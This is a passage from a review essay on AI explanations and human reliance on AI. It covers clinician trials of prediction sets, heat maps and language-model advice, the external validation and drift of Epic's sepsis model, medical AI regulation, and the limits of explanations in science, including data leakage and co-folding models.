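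In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) got a less favourable result with 600 participants. On ordinary photographs, prediction sets were no better than a list of the model's top answers and sometimes worse. They helped on photographs that the researchers had blurred or otherwise distorted. One likely reason the result differs from that of Cresswell and colleagues is that the lists in this experiment included the model's probabilities, which Cresswell and colleagues had left out. There were also many more possible labels, and some prediction sets contained dozens of answers.

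The closest thing to a trial with medical experts is *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* by Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025). They divided 62 cardiologists into two groups to read recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group saw a single suggested diagnosis for each recording, and the other saw a set of them. The sets improved accuracy, most clearly on complex cases and among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. The differences were 0.53 and 0.67 standard deviations, conventionally medium-sized effects. But the researchers only simulated the AI, so the study shows that cardiologists can benefit from a well-chosen set of diagnoses, not that a working model would supply one. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that conformal sets for cervical cell samples reliably contained the true class but often included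 classes that experts considered unlikely.

Designers also have to decide whether experts may choose an answer outside the set. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), Straitouri and colleagues found that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. This restriction may suit tasks where the model is more reliable than the user. In the intensive care example, however, it would have stopped doctors from predicting death for 84 percent of the patients who died.

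## Medicine: what the tools do for clinicians and patients

Clinicians can misuse a model's advice in two ways: by following it when it is wrong, or by overriding it when it is right. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) calls avoiding both errors appropriate reliance. If a model is right in a share a of cases, the accuracy of a clinician who uses it is

a × P(clinician right | model right) + (1 − a) × P(clinician right | model wrong)

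An explanation that only makes a model's advice more persuasive makes clinicians more likely to accept that advice, whether it is right or wrong. Overall accuracy may improve, because the model is usually right, but the explanation does harm when the model is wrong and the clinician most needs a warning. An explanation works as a safeguard only if it makes clinicians more likely to reject wrong advice.

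Clinicians can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

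### Heat maps as protection against a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps would protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

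Participants assessed the first two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0 percent. The next six cases came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

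The table gives the change from baseline in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered more than half of the loss. The trial gives no reason to depend on heat maps, though it does not prove that they are useless.

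The conditions also favoured the heat maps in one respect. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations were meant to be obvious, showing that the model relied only on areas unrelated to the disease, whereas real shortcuts are often harder to see. But the participants were not radiologists, and they were answering an online survey, where mistakes had no consequences.

### Boxes that speed up agreement

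A team led by Johns Hopkins University researchers compared two kinds of explanation in a 2022 online experiment. They gave 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-ray cases with simulated AI advice that was correct for six and wrong for two. One group saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a global explanation, a typical training image of the suggested diagnosis.

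| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the X-ray | Typical image |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Only the difference for correct advice was statistically significant, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference for wrong advice. If both estimates are right, boxes improve decisions overall as long as the AI is correct more than a quarter of the time, which any usable product would be.

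The gain arose because physicians who saw boxes spent less time on the advice and agreed with it faster, whether or not it was correct. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification. The physicians seemed unaware of it, since their ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ detectably between the two kinds of explanation. A hospital that chose between products by asking its doctors which explanation they preferred would have missed the effect.

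Unexpectedly, when the AI's advice was correct, boxes improved radiologists' performance only if the AI reported low confidence, and other physicians' performance only if it reported high confidence. This may be because radiologists can use a box to check an uncertain suggestion and other physicians cannot.

No group in this experiment received advice without an explanation, so the results cannot show whether either kind of explanation is better than none. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand, and a real heat map would often be less accurate.

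### How much an explanation adds to a prediction

Other experiments did make that comparison. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with AI, then with AI and SmoothGrad heat maps. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested explanations modelled on how dermatologists describe skin lesions. The table shows both experiments next to the standard model from Jabbour and colleagues' trial.

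| Clinicians and task | Accuracy with AI | With AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain MRI | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% |

The dermatologists' average gain was statistically significant, but while 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Seeing the prediction raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5 percent, and adding the heat maps brought no significant further gain.

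*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Counting studies ignores their size and quality, but the small numbers in the table are consistent with the count. With a good model, explanations seem to improve performance by between zero and a few percentage points.

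Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys and simulations. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used a simulated AI. Developers of actual products have added little evidence. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of tools for scans at the bedside or in the clinic. Fifteen did not mention explanations, and none tested whether explanations affected a decision.

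### Advice in the words of a language model

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which might be easier for a doctor to check than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI, and three other groups received uncorrected advice from GPT-4, each in a different format.

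| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Share who followed the advice when both diagnosis and reasons were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors. The last column does not support this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. This comparison is rough, since the model was wrong on only four or five cases in each format.

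Part of the gain probably came from better advice, although GPT-4 got only one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning had no significant effect when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. But that analysis discards the cases where the format mattered most, and a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The result is promising, but it does not settle whether doctors benefit from the reasons or only from the more accurate answers.

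The ranked list did worst by this measure, which is surprising because doctors are trained to think in such lists. The prediction sets of the previous section could have the same problem, since people may take the first item in a set even when the right answer is further down.

Wrong AI suggestions can still mislead doctors who have been trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70 percent did. Half of the physicians received error-free suggestions, and the rest received suggestions to which the researchers had added serious errors. The physicians given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

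A warning about reliability may work better than an explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averaged across three language models from different families. This group scored significantly higher than the group that saw only the recommendations.

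The traffic light resembles the measure of certainty that the Toronto doctors asked for. Its benefit depends on the other models catching the errors, and they may miss subtle ones that all language models tend to make. In the trial, half of the advice was wrong by design, so a warning was useful far more often than it would be with a good product.

Experience offers clinicians some protection against a model's mistakes. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites dermatology experiments in which explanations written by language models increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. The protection is only partial, since even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study followed many wrong suggestions.

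### Whether explanations are a false hope

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) anticipated many of these results in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to create justified trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when a clinician is deciding about one patient. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve those goals, and caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

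They argue that a doctor who sees a highlighted area on a scan usually cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense for that patient and falls back on intuition, but that someone who studies explanations across many patients can look for patterns and test them. Other critics add that medicine already uses drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that a hospital can insist on thorough validation and decide separately whether it also needs explanations. They also object to the comparison with drugs, pointing out that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to understand how the machines can fail.

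Cinà and colleagues think the criticism applies mainly to images. A heat map that highlights a kidney doesn't show whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But each feature in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor who learns that body mass index and glucose were important to a prediction can consider whether that makes sense.

This distinction is fair but solves only half of the problem. Although the doctor knows what glucose is, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a SHAP score for glucose does not show whether a slightly higher value would have raised or lowered the predicted risk. With an additive model, the doctor could read this from the glucose curve.

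A better argument in the reply is that explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before a trial. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. An explanation could reveal the asthma rule, for example, which would have passed validation on past records. Ghassemi and colleagues' objection concerns decisions about individual patients, so it does not rule out this use.

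Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, also defend the use of explanations in clinical practice. They cite an experiment in which adding heat maps to an AI's predictions made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. With the heat maps, radiologists followed the model more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong, as a safeguard should help them do. Heat maps can therefore work in some conditions, but nobody has established which ones.

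Hatherley and colleagues also point out that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and that other people rely on those reasons anyway. This comparison seems to me a weak defence of heat maps in particular, because a doctor can question a colleague and knows from past cases how far to trust them. Hatherley and colleagues partly accept this, since they recommend combining explanations with information about a system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses.

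Melissa McCradden and the lawyer Ian Stedman argue that a good clinical decision must be legally defensible as well as good for the patient, according to the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024). But they consider it "problematic" at present to require an explanation of each prediction.

The trials since 2021 mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues on the narrow question of individual decisions. Explanations have been more useful to people who examine a model before its release, as in the audit of the COVID-19 detectors. But validation protects patients only if somebody does it before hospitals rely on the model.

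### The Epic sepsis model

By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals were using a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The model calculated a risk score from each patient's record throughout the stay, and a high score could trigger an alert. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but few outsiders had checked the model's performance.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, about 7 percent. The model's AUC was 0.63.

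| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Sepsis with an alert | 843 (33% of sepsis cases) |
| Sepsis without an alert | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |

Staff would therefore have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis (6,971 / 843 ≈ 8.3), assuming they assessed each patient once. If they had reassessed patients at every high score to find sepsis that would develop within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case.

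Even these figures overstate the model's usefulness, because doctors had already recognised many of the 843 cases. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the model flagged 38 patients for each one it might have helped.

Epic objected that the team had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers should before using it. Tuning the alert threshold can trade missed cases against false alarms, but it cannot change the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Retraining the model on local data could change the AUC.

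*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at Michigan, suggests why a sepsis model can look better than it is. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.87 when the study counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to guessing, with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from tests and treatment that doctors had already started. The T-FIX criterion that counts early antibiotics as evidence of sepsis could lead to the same mistake.

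STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised the model, changing its definition of sepsis and the data it used, and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes address the main criticisms. But local training also gives each hospital a somewhat different model, so a validation at Michigan is weak evidence about the versions used elsewhere, and each hospital has to measure how well its own version performs.

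### How performance drifts

A model that passes local validation can still get worse, because distribution shift also happens over time within one hospital. For example, staff may change how they record a diagnosis, or new treatments may alter the link between symptoms and outcomes. Researchers call the resulting change in performance "drift".

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Andrew Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model around the first wave of COVID-19. Daily alerts rose by 43 percent even though the number of patients in hospital fell by 35 percent. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

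A model can also appear to have drifted because it is working. If doctors act on a sepsis alert and prevent the sepsis, the records show a high predicted risk followed by no disease, so the model seems to overestimate risk. Retraining it on those records would lead it to predict low risk for such patients, through the same mechanism that produced the asthma rule.

The quickest way to monitor a model is to track its inputs and outputs, such as the share of missing laboratory values or the number of alerts per day. This doesn't require diagnoses and would have caught the rise in 2020 within days. But, as with coverage, a change in the inputs is a poor indicator of a change in accuracy.

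Monitoring accuracy itself requires outcomes. One simple method compares the number of cases that occur in a month with the number the model predicted. If pᵢ is the predicted risk for patient i, then

expected cases = Σᵢ pᵢ

standard deviation = √( Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) )

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month and the model gives each a 7 percent risk of sepsis. The expected number of cases is 70, with a standard deviation of about 8. Staff might investigate when a month's count is more than three standard deviations from 70, which means below 46 or above 94.

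If the true rate rises to 10 percent, the count will probably exceed the limit in the first month. If it rises only to 8 percent, the average count is 80, which looks normal in any one month, and the cumulative excess takes about six months to reach three standard deviations. A small hospital would need years to detect the same change.

This check covers only the overall rate. Staff also have to repeat it for separate groups, each with fewer patients, and check how well the model ranks patients.

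### From simulated cases to the ward

Newer systems can work through a case as well as score a scan or a record. In October 2026, Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence*, which describes a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the physicians.

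These differences are large. The test is also much closer to practice than an exam question, because MAI-DxO had to decide which facts to look for, whereas an exam supplies all the relevant ones. The emergency cases counter the objection that a system might excel only at the rare diseases that journals tend to feature.

The study is weaker evidence about hospital wards. Real patients may be confused, forgetful or asleep, so they can't always answer questions as a simulated patient does. The study used generalists for comparison, but hospital doctors can call a specialist or ask a colleague. Diagnosis is also only one step in care, and a patient benefits if the right diagnosis changes the treatment and the treatment works.

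The comparison also set the AI against doctors, whereas a hospital would usually have a doctor use the AI. The accuracy of the AI alone is a poor guide to how well doctors perform with it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

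Later tools do somewhat better because they build the AI into the consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with an assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses, and in 62.3 percent without it. However, the doctors without the assistant could not use any reference material, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

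Their study also shows how to measure overreliance properly. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, 55.8 percent of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it. The software also recorded what the assistant would have suggested in consultations where nobody saw its suggestions. In those consultations, 38.8 percent of first diagnoses matched the wrong suggestion anyway, because some cases mislead both doctors and the assistant. The remaining difference of 17 points may be overreliance, though it was not statistically significant.

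The most informative evidence comes from Kenya, where the clinic network Penda Health uses a language model called AI Consult to check clinicians' decisions and warn them of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), Penda and OpenAI's study of 39,849 visits, reported 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

A randomised trial followed, and its results were published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. According to ReachMD, the trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved the quality of clinicians' notes and decisions. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients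 with AI support and 2.0 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Despite this result, better decisions may still make a difference to patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so there are few failures to prevent. Even a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 92,000 of them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.75 percent. Epocrates likewise reports that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest gains. An effect on survival would be easier to detect in sepsis or intensive care, where more patients are at risk of dying.

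Short trials also miss what happens to doctors over years. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2025 study in which endoscopists who had routinely used AI became worse at detecting abnormalities without it. If that finding holds up, doctors who are supposed to catch a model's mistakes may gradually lose the skill to do so.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, which seldom requires a trial of patient outcomes. FDA clearance is therefore much weaker evidence of benefit than drug approval.

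A significant change to a medical device needs a new submission to the FDA, which made updates a problem under the old rules. In 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan could cover retraining a model on new data and testing it on sealed cases to find what the update breaks.

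Monitoring after release is less settled. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift.

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, adds duties to the EU's existing rules for medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body must assess the device. The manufacturer must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep technical records, and monitor the system after its release. It must also disclose the system's purpose and limitations, as Padmanabhan and colleagues note.

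The Act also requires human oversight, and the people responsible for it must remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, given that a 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from it. The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 August 2028.

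US law on decision support relies more directly on explanations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so it needs no FDA review. To qualify for this exemption, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on it. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 and became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation.

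The exemption assumes that clinicians will notice a bad recommendation if they can see the basis for it, but the evidence for this is poor. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians a pneumonia model's heat maps, which highlighted bones, but the maps prevented less than half of the drop in accuracy that the model caused. A language model's written reasons are even less reliable for review, because they may not be the reasons for its answer.

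## Science: from a model's output to a claim about nature

A hospital can use a sepsis model well without learning anything new about sepsis, but scientists often train models to find out how something works. Explanations seem to help with this by showing which features a model relies on. However, those features may not matter in nature, even if the model predicts the phenomenon accurately and the explanation is faithful.

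### Why accuracy and faithfulness are not enough

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this conclusion does not follow, however good the model and the explanation are. A reliability test compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a faithfulness test compares the explanation with the model, but neither compares how the model works with how nature works.

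A faithful explanation of a model can be a false description of nature, as Ptolemy's astronomy shows. It treated each planet as moving around a small circle whose centre moved around a larger one, and it predicted the planets' positions fairly well for centuries. A faithful explanation of its calculations would describe the small circles, although planets do not move on them.

Oh and Jin use f for the phenomenon, h for a model that approximates f, and g = E(h) for the explanation that a method E derives from h. Reliability depends on how well h(x) matches f(x), and faithfulness on how well g describes h. Neither comparison tests how f produces its outcomes, so perfect scores on both would not reveal it. This is true even of more detailed explanations. For example, a sparse autoencoder may show a great deal about a model of proteins without showing whether the features it finds correspond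 to anything in a cell.

The COVID-19 detectors are an easy case. Heat maps showed the networks' reliance on side markers just as they would show reliance on hazy lungs, so it took knowledge of X-rays to recognise the markers as spurious. The networks also performed worse at new hospitals.

A shortcut that holds everywhere is harder to catch. If technicians at every hospital position sick patients differently from healthy ones, no validation study can distinguish a model that uses the position from one that uses the lungs. Testing both models on a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them. If no such patient can be found, someone has to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both options require knowledge that neither the model nor its explanation contains.

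Oh and Jin's most extreme case is a model that matches nature on every possible input. They argue that even this model might work by different means, just as an abacus and a calculator produce the same sums. That seems right about inner workings, but the argument seems to go too far when applied to a phenomenon's counterfactual organisation, which Oh and Jin also count as part of its structure. A model that gave the right outcome for every input, including inputs that an experimenter had set deliberately, would correctly predict what happens when any input changes. No real model comes close to this, so the objection matters little in practice.

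Oh and Jin conclude that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can support a claim about how a phenomenon might work (a "how-possibly" claim) but cannot establish how it does work (a "how-actually" claim). Even a how-possibly claim needs some outside support, such as a theory that makes it plausible or an experiment that could test it, because the feature the explanation identifies may be an artefact of the training data. Building causal assumptions into the model doesn't avoid the problem, because the causal structure then comes from those assumptions.

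A reliabilist, who thinks a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, might reply that a good track record is enough. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions and object only when the claim concerns a mechanism. Much of science needs only accurate outputs, however the model produces them, as when an astronomer counts spiral galaxies or a chemist chooses which molecules to test. But a track record is evidence only about cases like those in it. A chemist who redesigns a protein is asking about a new kind of case, and knowing the mechanism is one of the few ways to tell whether the model will still work there.

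### What voids and clusters contribute to a prediction

Cosmologists want to know Ωₘ, the fraction of the universe's energy that is matter, and σ₈, a measure of how unevenly that matter is spread. They cannot observe either number directly, but they can measure the shapes of about 100 million galaxies, which look slightly distorted because matter bends their light on its way to Earth. From these distortions they make a map of matter, called a weak lensing map. They train a network to recover the two numbers using maps from simulations, where they can choose Ωₘ and σ₈ themselves.

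You et al. turned such a network into a Sum-of-Parts model, which adds up weighted predictions from groups of pixels. Working with cosmologists, they looked at the weights of groups corresponding to nearly empty voids and dense clusters.

| Average weight when predicting | Voids | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Matter density, Ωₘ | 50.7% | 34.0% |
| Unevenness, σ₈ | 41.5% | 28.5% |

Many voids had a weight of 100 percent, meaning the model based its whole prediction on that group. Most clusters had lower weights.

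The weights describe the model's final sum exactly, but they do not measure how much information voids contain. Other groups might have supported an equally good prediction without the voids. Voids also cover far more of the sky than clusters, and You and colleagues ask whether the voids' larger weight is surprising.

The labels are rough too. To score how well groups matched these structures, You and colleagues counted a group as a void if more than 60 percent of its pixels were below zero, the average density, and the sum of all its pixels was also below zero. They counted it as a cluster if more than 1.5 percent of its pixels were over three standard deviations above zero. A map has 4,356 pixels and each group contains about a fifth of them, so about 13 pixels above that threshold could make a group a cluster, whatever the other 850 or so looked like. A group could also meet both definitions.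 The model is less accurate than the network it came from, so the network may rely on other structures.

You and colleagues point out that their result agrees with earlier work by Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues (2020). In *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing*, they computed saliency maps for a network trained on simulated maps from 101 possible universes. They first checked seven saliency methods by randomising the network's weights. Only the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input passed. Deep Taylor decomposition, which failed, produced nearly the same map for the random network as for the trained one, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

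With the two methods that passed, regions of below-average density accounted for 83 to 86 percent of the total attribution in maps without noise. Real maps are noisy because galaxies have irregular shapes of their own, which are easy to confuse with the distortion caused by matter. When Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues added a realistic amount of this noise, the share of the low-density regions fell to between 2 and 13 percent, and regions more than three standard deviations above average accounted for 36 to 68 percent.

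The two studies therefore agree about maps without noise, but the earlier one suggests that the result would reverse on maps like those from a telescope. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both used simulated maps and networks of the same design. Schuster and Boge note that agreement between methods supports a result only if the methods are not prone to the same errors. Better support comes from an earlier study that Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues cite, which found that large voids held most of the cosmological information in simulated maps with somewhat less noise.

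Oh and Jin's gap is narrower here than in much of biology. Cosmologists wrote the laws of gravity into the simulations, so they already know how voids form in them. They want to know which parts of a map contain information about Ωₘ, and they can test that directly by training one network on maps with the voids hidden, another with the clusters hidden and a third with random regions of the same size hidden, and then comparing the errors.

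To count as a finding about the universe, the result would still have to hold up under realistic noise and measurement errors, and in simulations that treat gas and stars differently. Voids in a real survey would then have to give a value of Ωₘ that agreed with independent measurements, such as those from the oldest light in the universe. So far, the weights support a how-possibly claim that is worth testing.

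### Data leakage

So far we have assumed that the model predicts well, but many published accuracy figures are too high. A common reason is data leakage, in which a model is trained or tested with information it would not have in real use.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They have since extended the list. The latest version, from May 2024, covers 30 fields and 648 papers, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. It divides leakage into three broad types:

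- **No clean separation of training and test data.** The same patient may appear in both sets, or researchers may choose the features using all the data.
- **Illegitimate features.** A model that predicts high blood pressure might have access to the patient's prescriptions for it.
- **The wrong test set.** The test cases may differ from the ones the scientific claim is about, for instance because they are older than the training data when the claim concerns the future.

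Some of the reviews behind the list found errors in most of the papers they examined, including 156 of 171 in law. One review of brain imaging found them in only 18 of 122. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the total is a vast underestimate. This is plausible because the list can include only fields where someone has looked for errors.

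Kapoor and Narayanan themselves examined four prominent papers reporting that complex models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One paper had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. If this procedure also uses the outcomes, the filled-in values can reveal information about the test outcomes. Two others reused a dataset with the same defect, and the fourth used features that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

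These mistakes were in the code and data, so readers could not have found them in the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a standard form explaining why each type of leakage is absent. Researchers could still make false claims on the form, but reviewers would have something specific to check. It also helps to check for leakage before explaining the model, since a faithful explanation of a leaky model may describe only the leak.

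### Ligands that stay after their binding site is gone

Similar doubts surround co-folding models, which predict a protein's shape together with the position of a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug that binds to it. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that, on a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5 percent of ligands within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true position, and 93.2 percent when given the location of the binding site. But the paper also mentions concerns about leakage from the training set.

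Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four co-folding models by changing the binding site. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP and ran each model again. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay in the site.

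| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Where the models put ATP | Chance of staying bound in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | In the correct site | 61% |
| Glycine, which removes the side chains that hold ATP | In the same position, for all four models | 42% |
| Phenylalanine, which fills the site | In or near the site | 0% |
| Amino acids with dissimilar size and polarity | In the original site | 0% |

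The glycine result is weak evidence of a fault, because the simulation suggests that ATP could often remain there. The last two rows are much stronger evidence. In several of those predictions, atoms of the ligand and the protein overlapped, which is physically impossible.

The same thing happened across 285 protein–ligand pairs. Of the ligands AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly, more than half stayed in the same position after each kind of change. Its confidence scores were little help in identifying these cases. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, 78 percent had the ligand in its original position before the change, and between 42 and 52 percent still did afterward.

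Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because most of these models look up related proteins and use them as a guide. Changing 11 amino acids leaves most of the sequence intact, so the search probably returns the same relatives and the model makes much the same prediction. In natural proteins, a familiar sequence and a working binding site occur together, so ordinary tests cannot show which one a model relies on. The altered proteins separate the two, just as an X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would separate illness from position.

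The models did respond to some changes. As Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which should stop it from binding, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its binding site. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe Chai-1's response as the expected one, but in their own simulation the molecule with one methyl group stayed bound 81 percent of the time.

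The experiment has two other limits. The physics simulations are models too, and nobody measured the altered proteins in a laboratory. The co-folding models also must place the ligand somewhere, so they cannot directly indicate that it does not bind.

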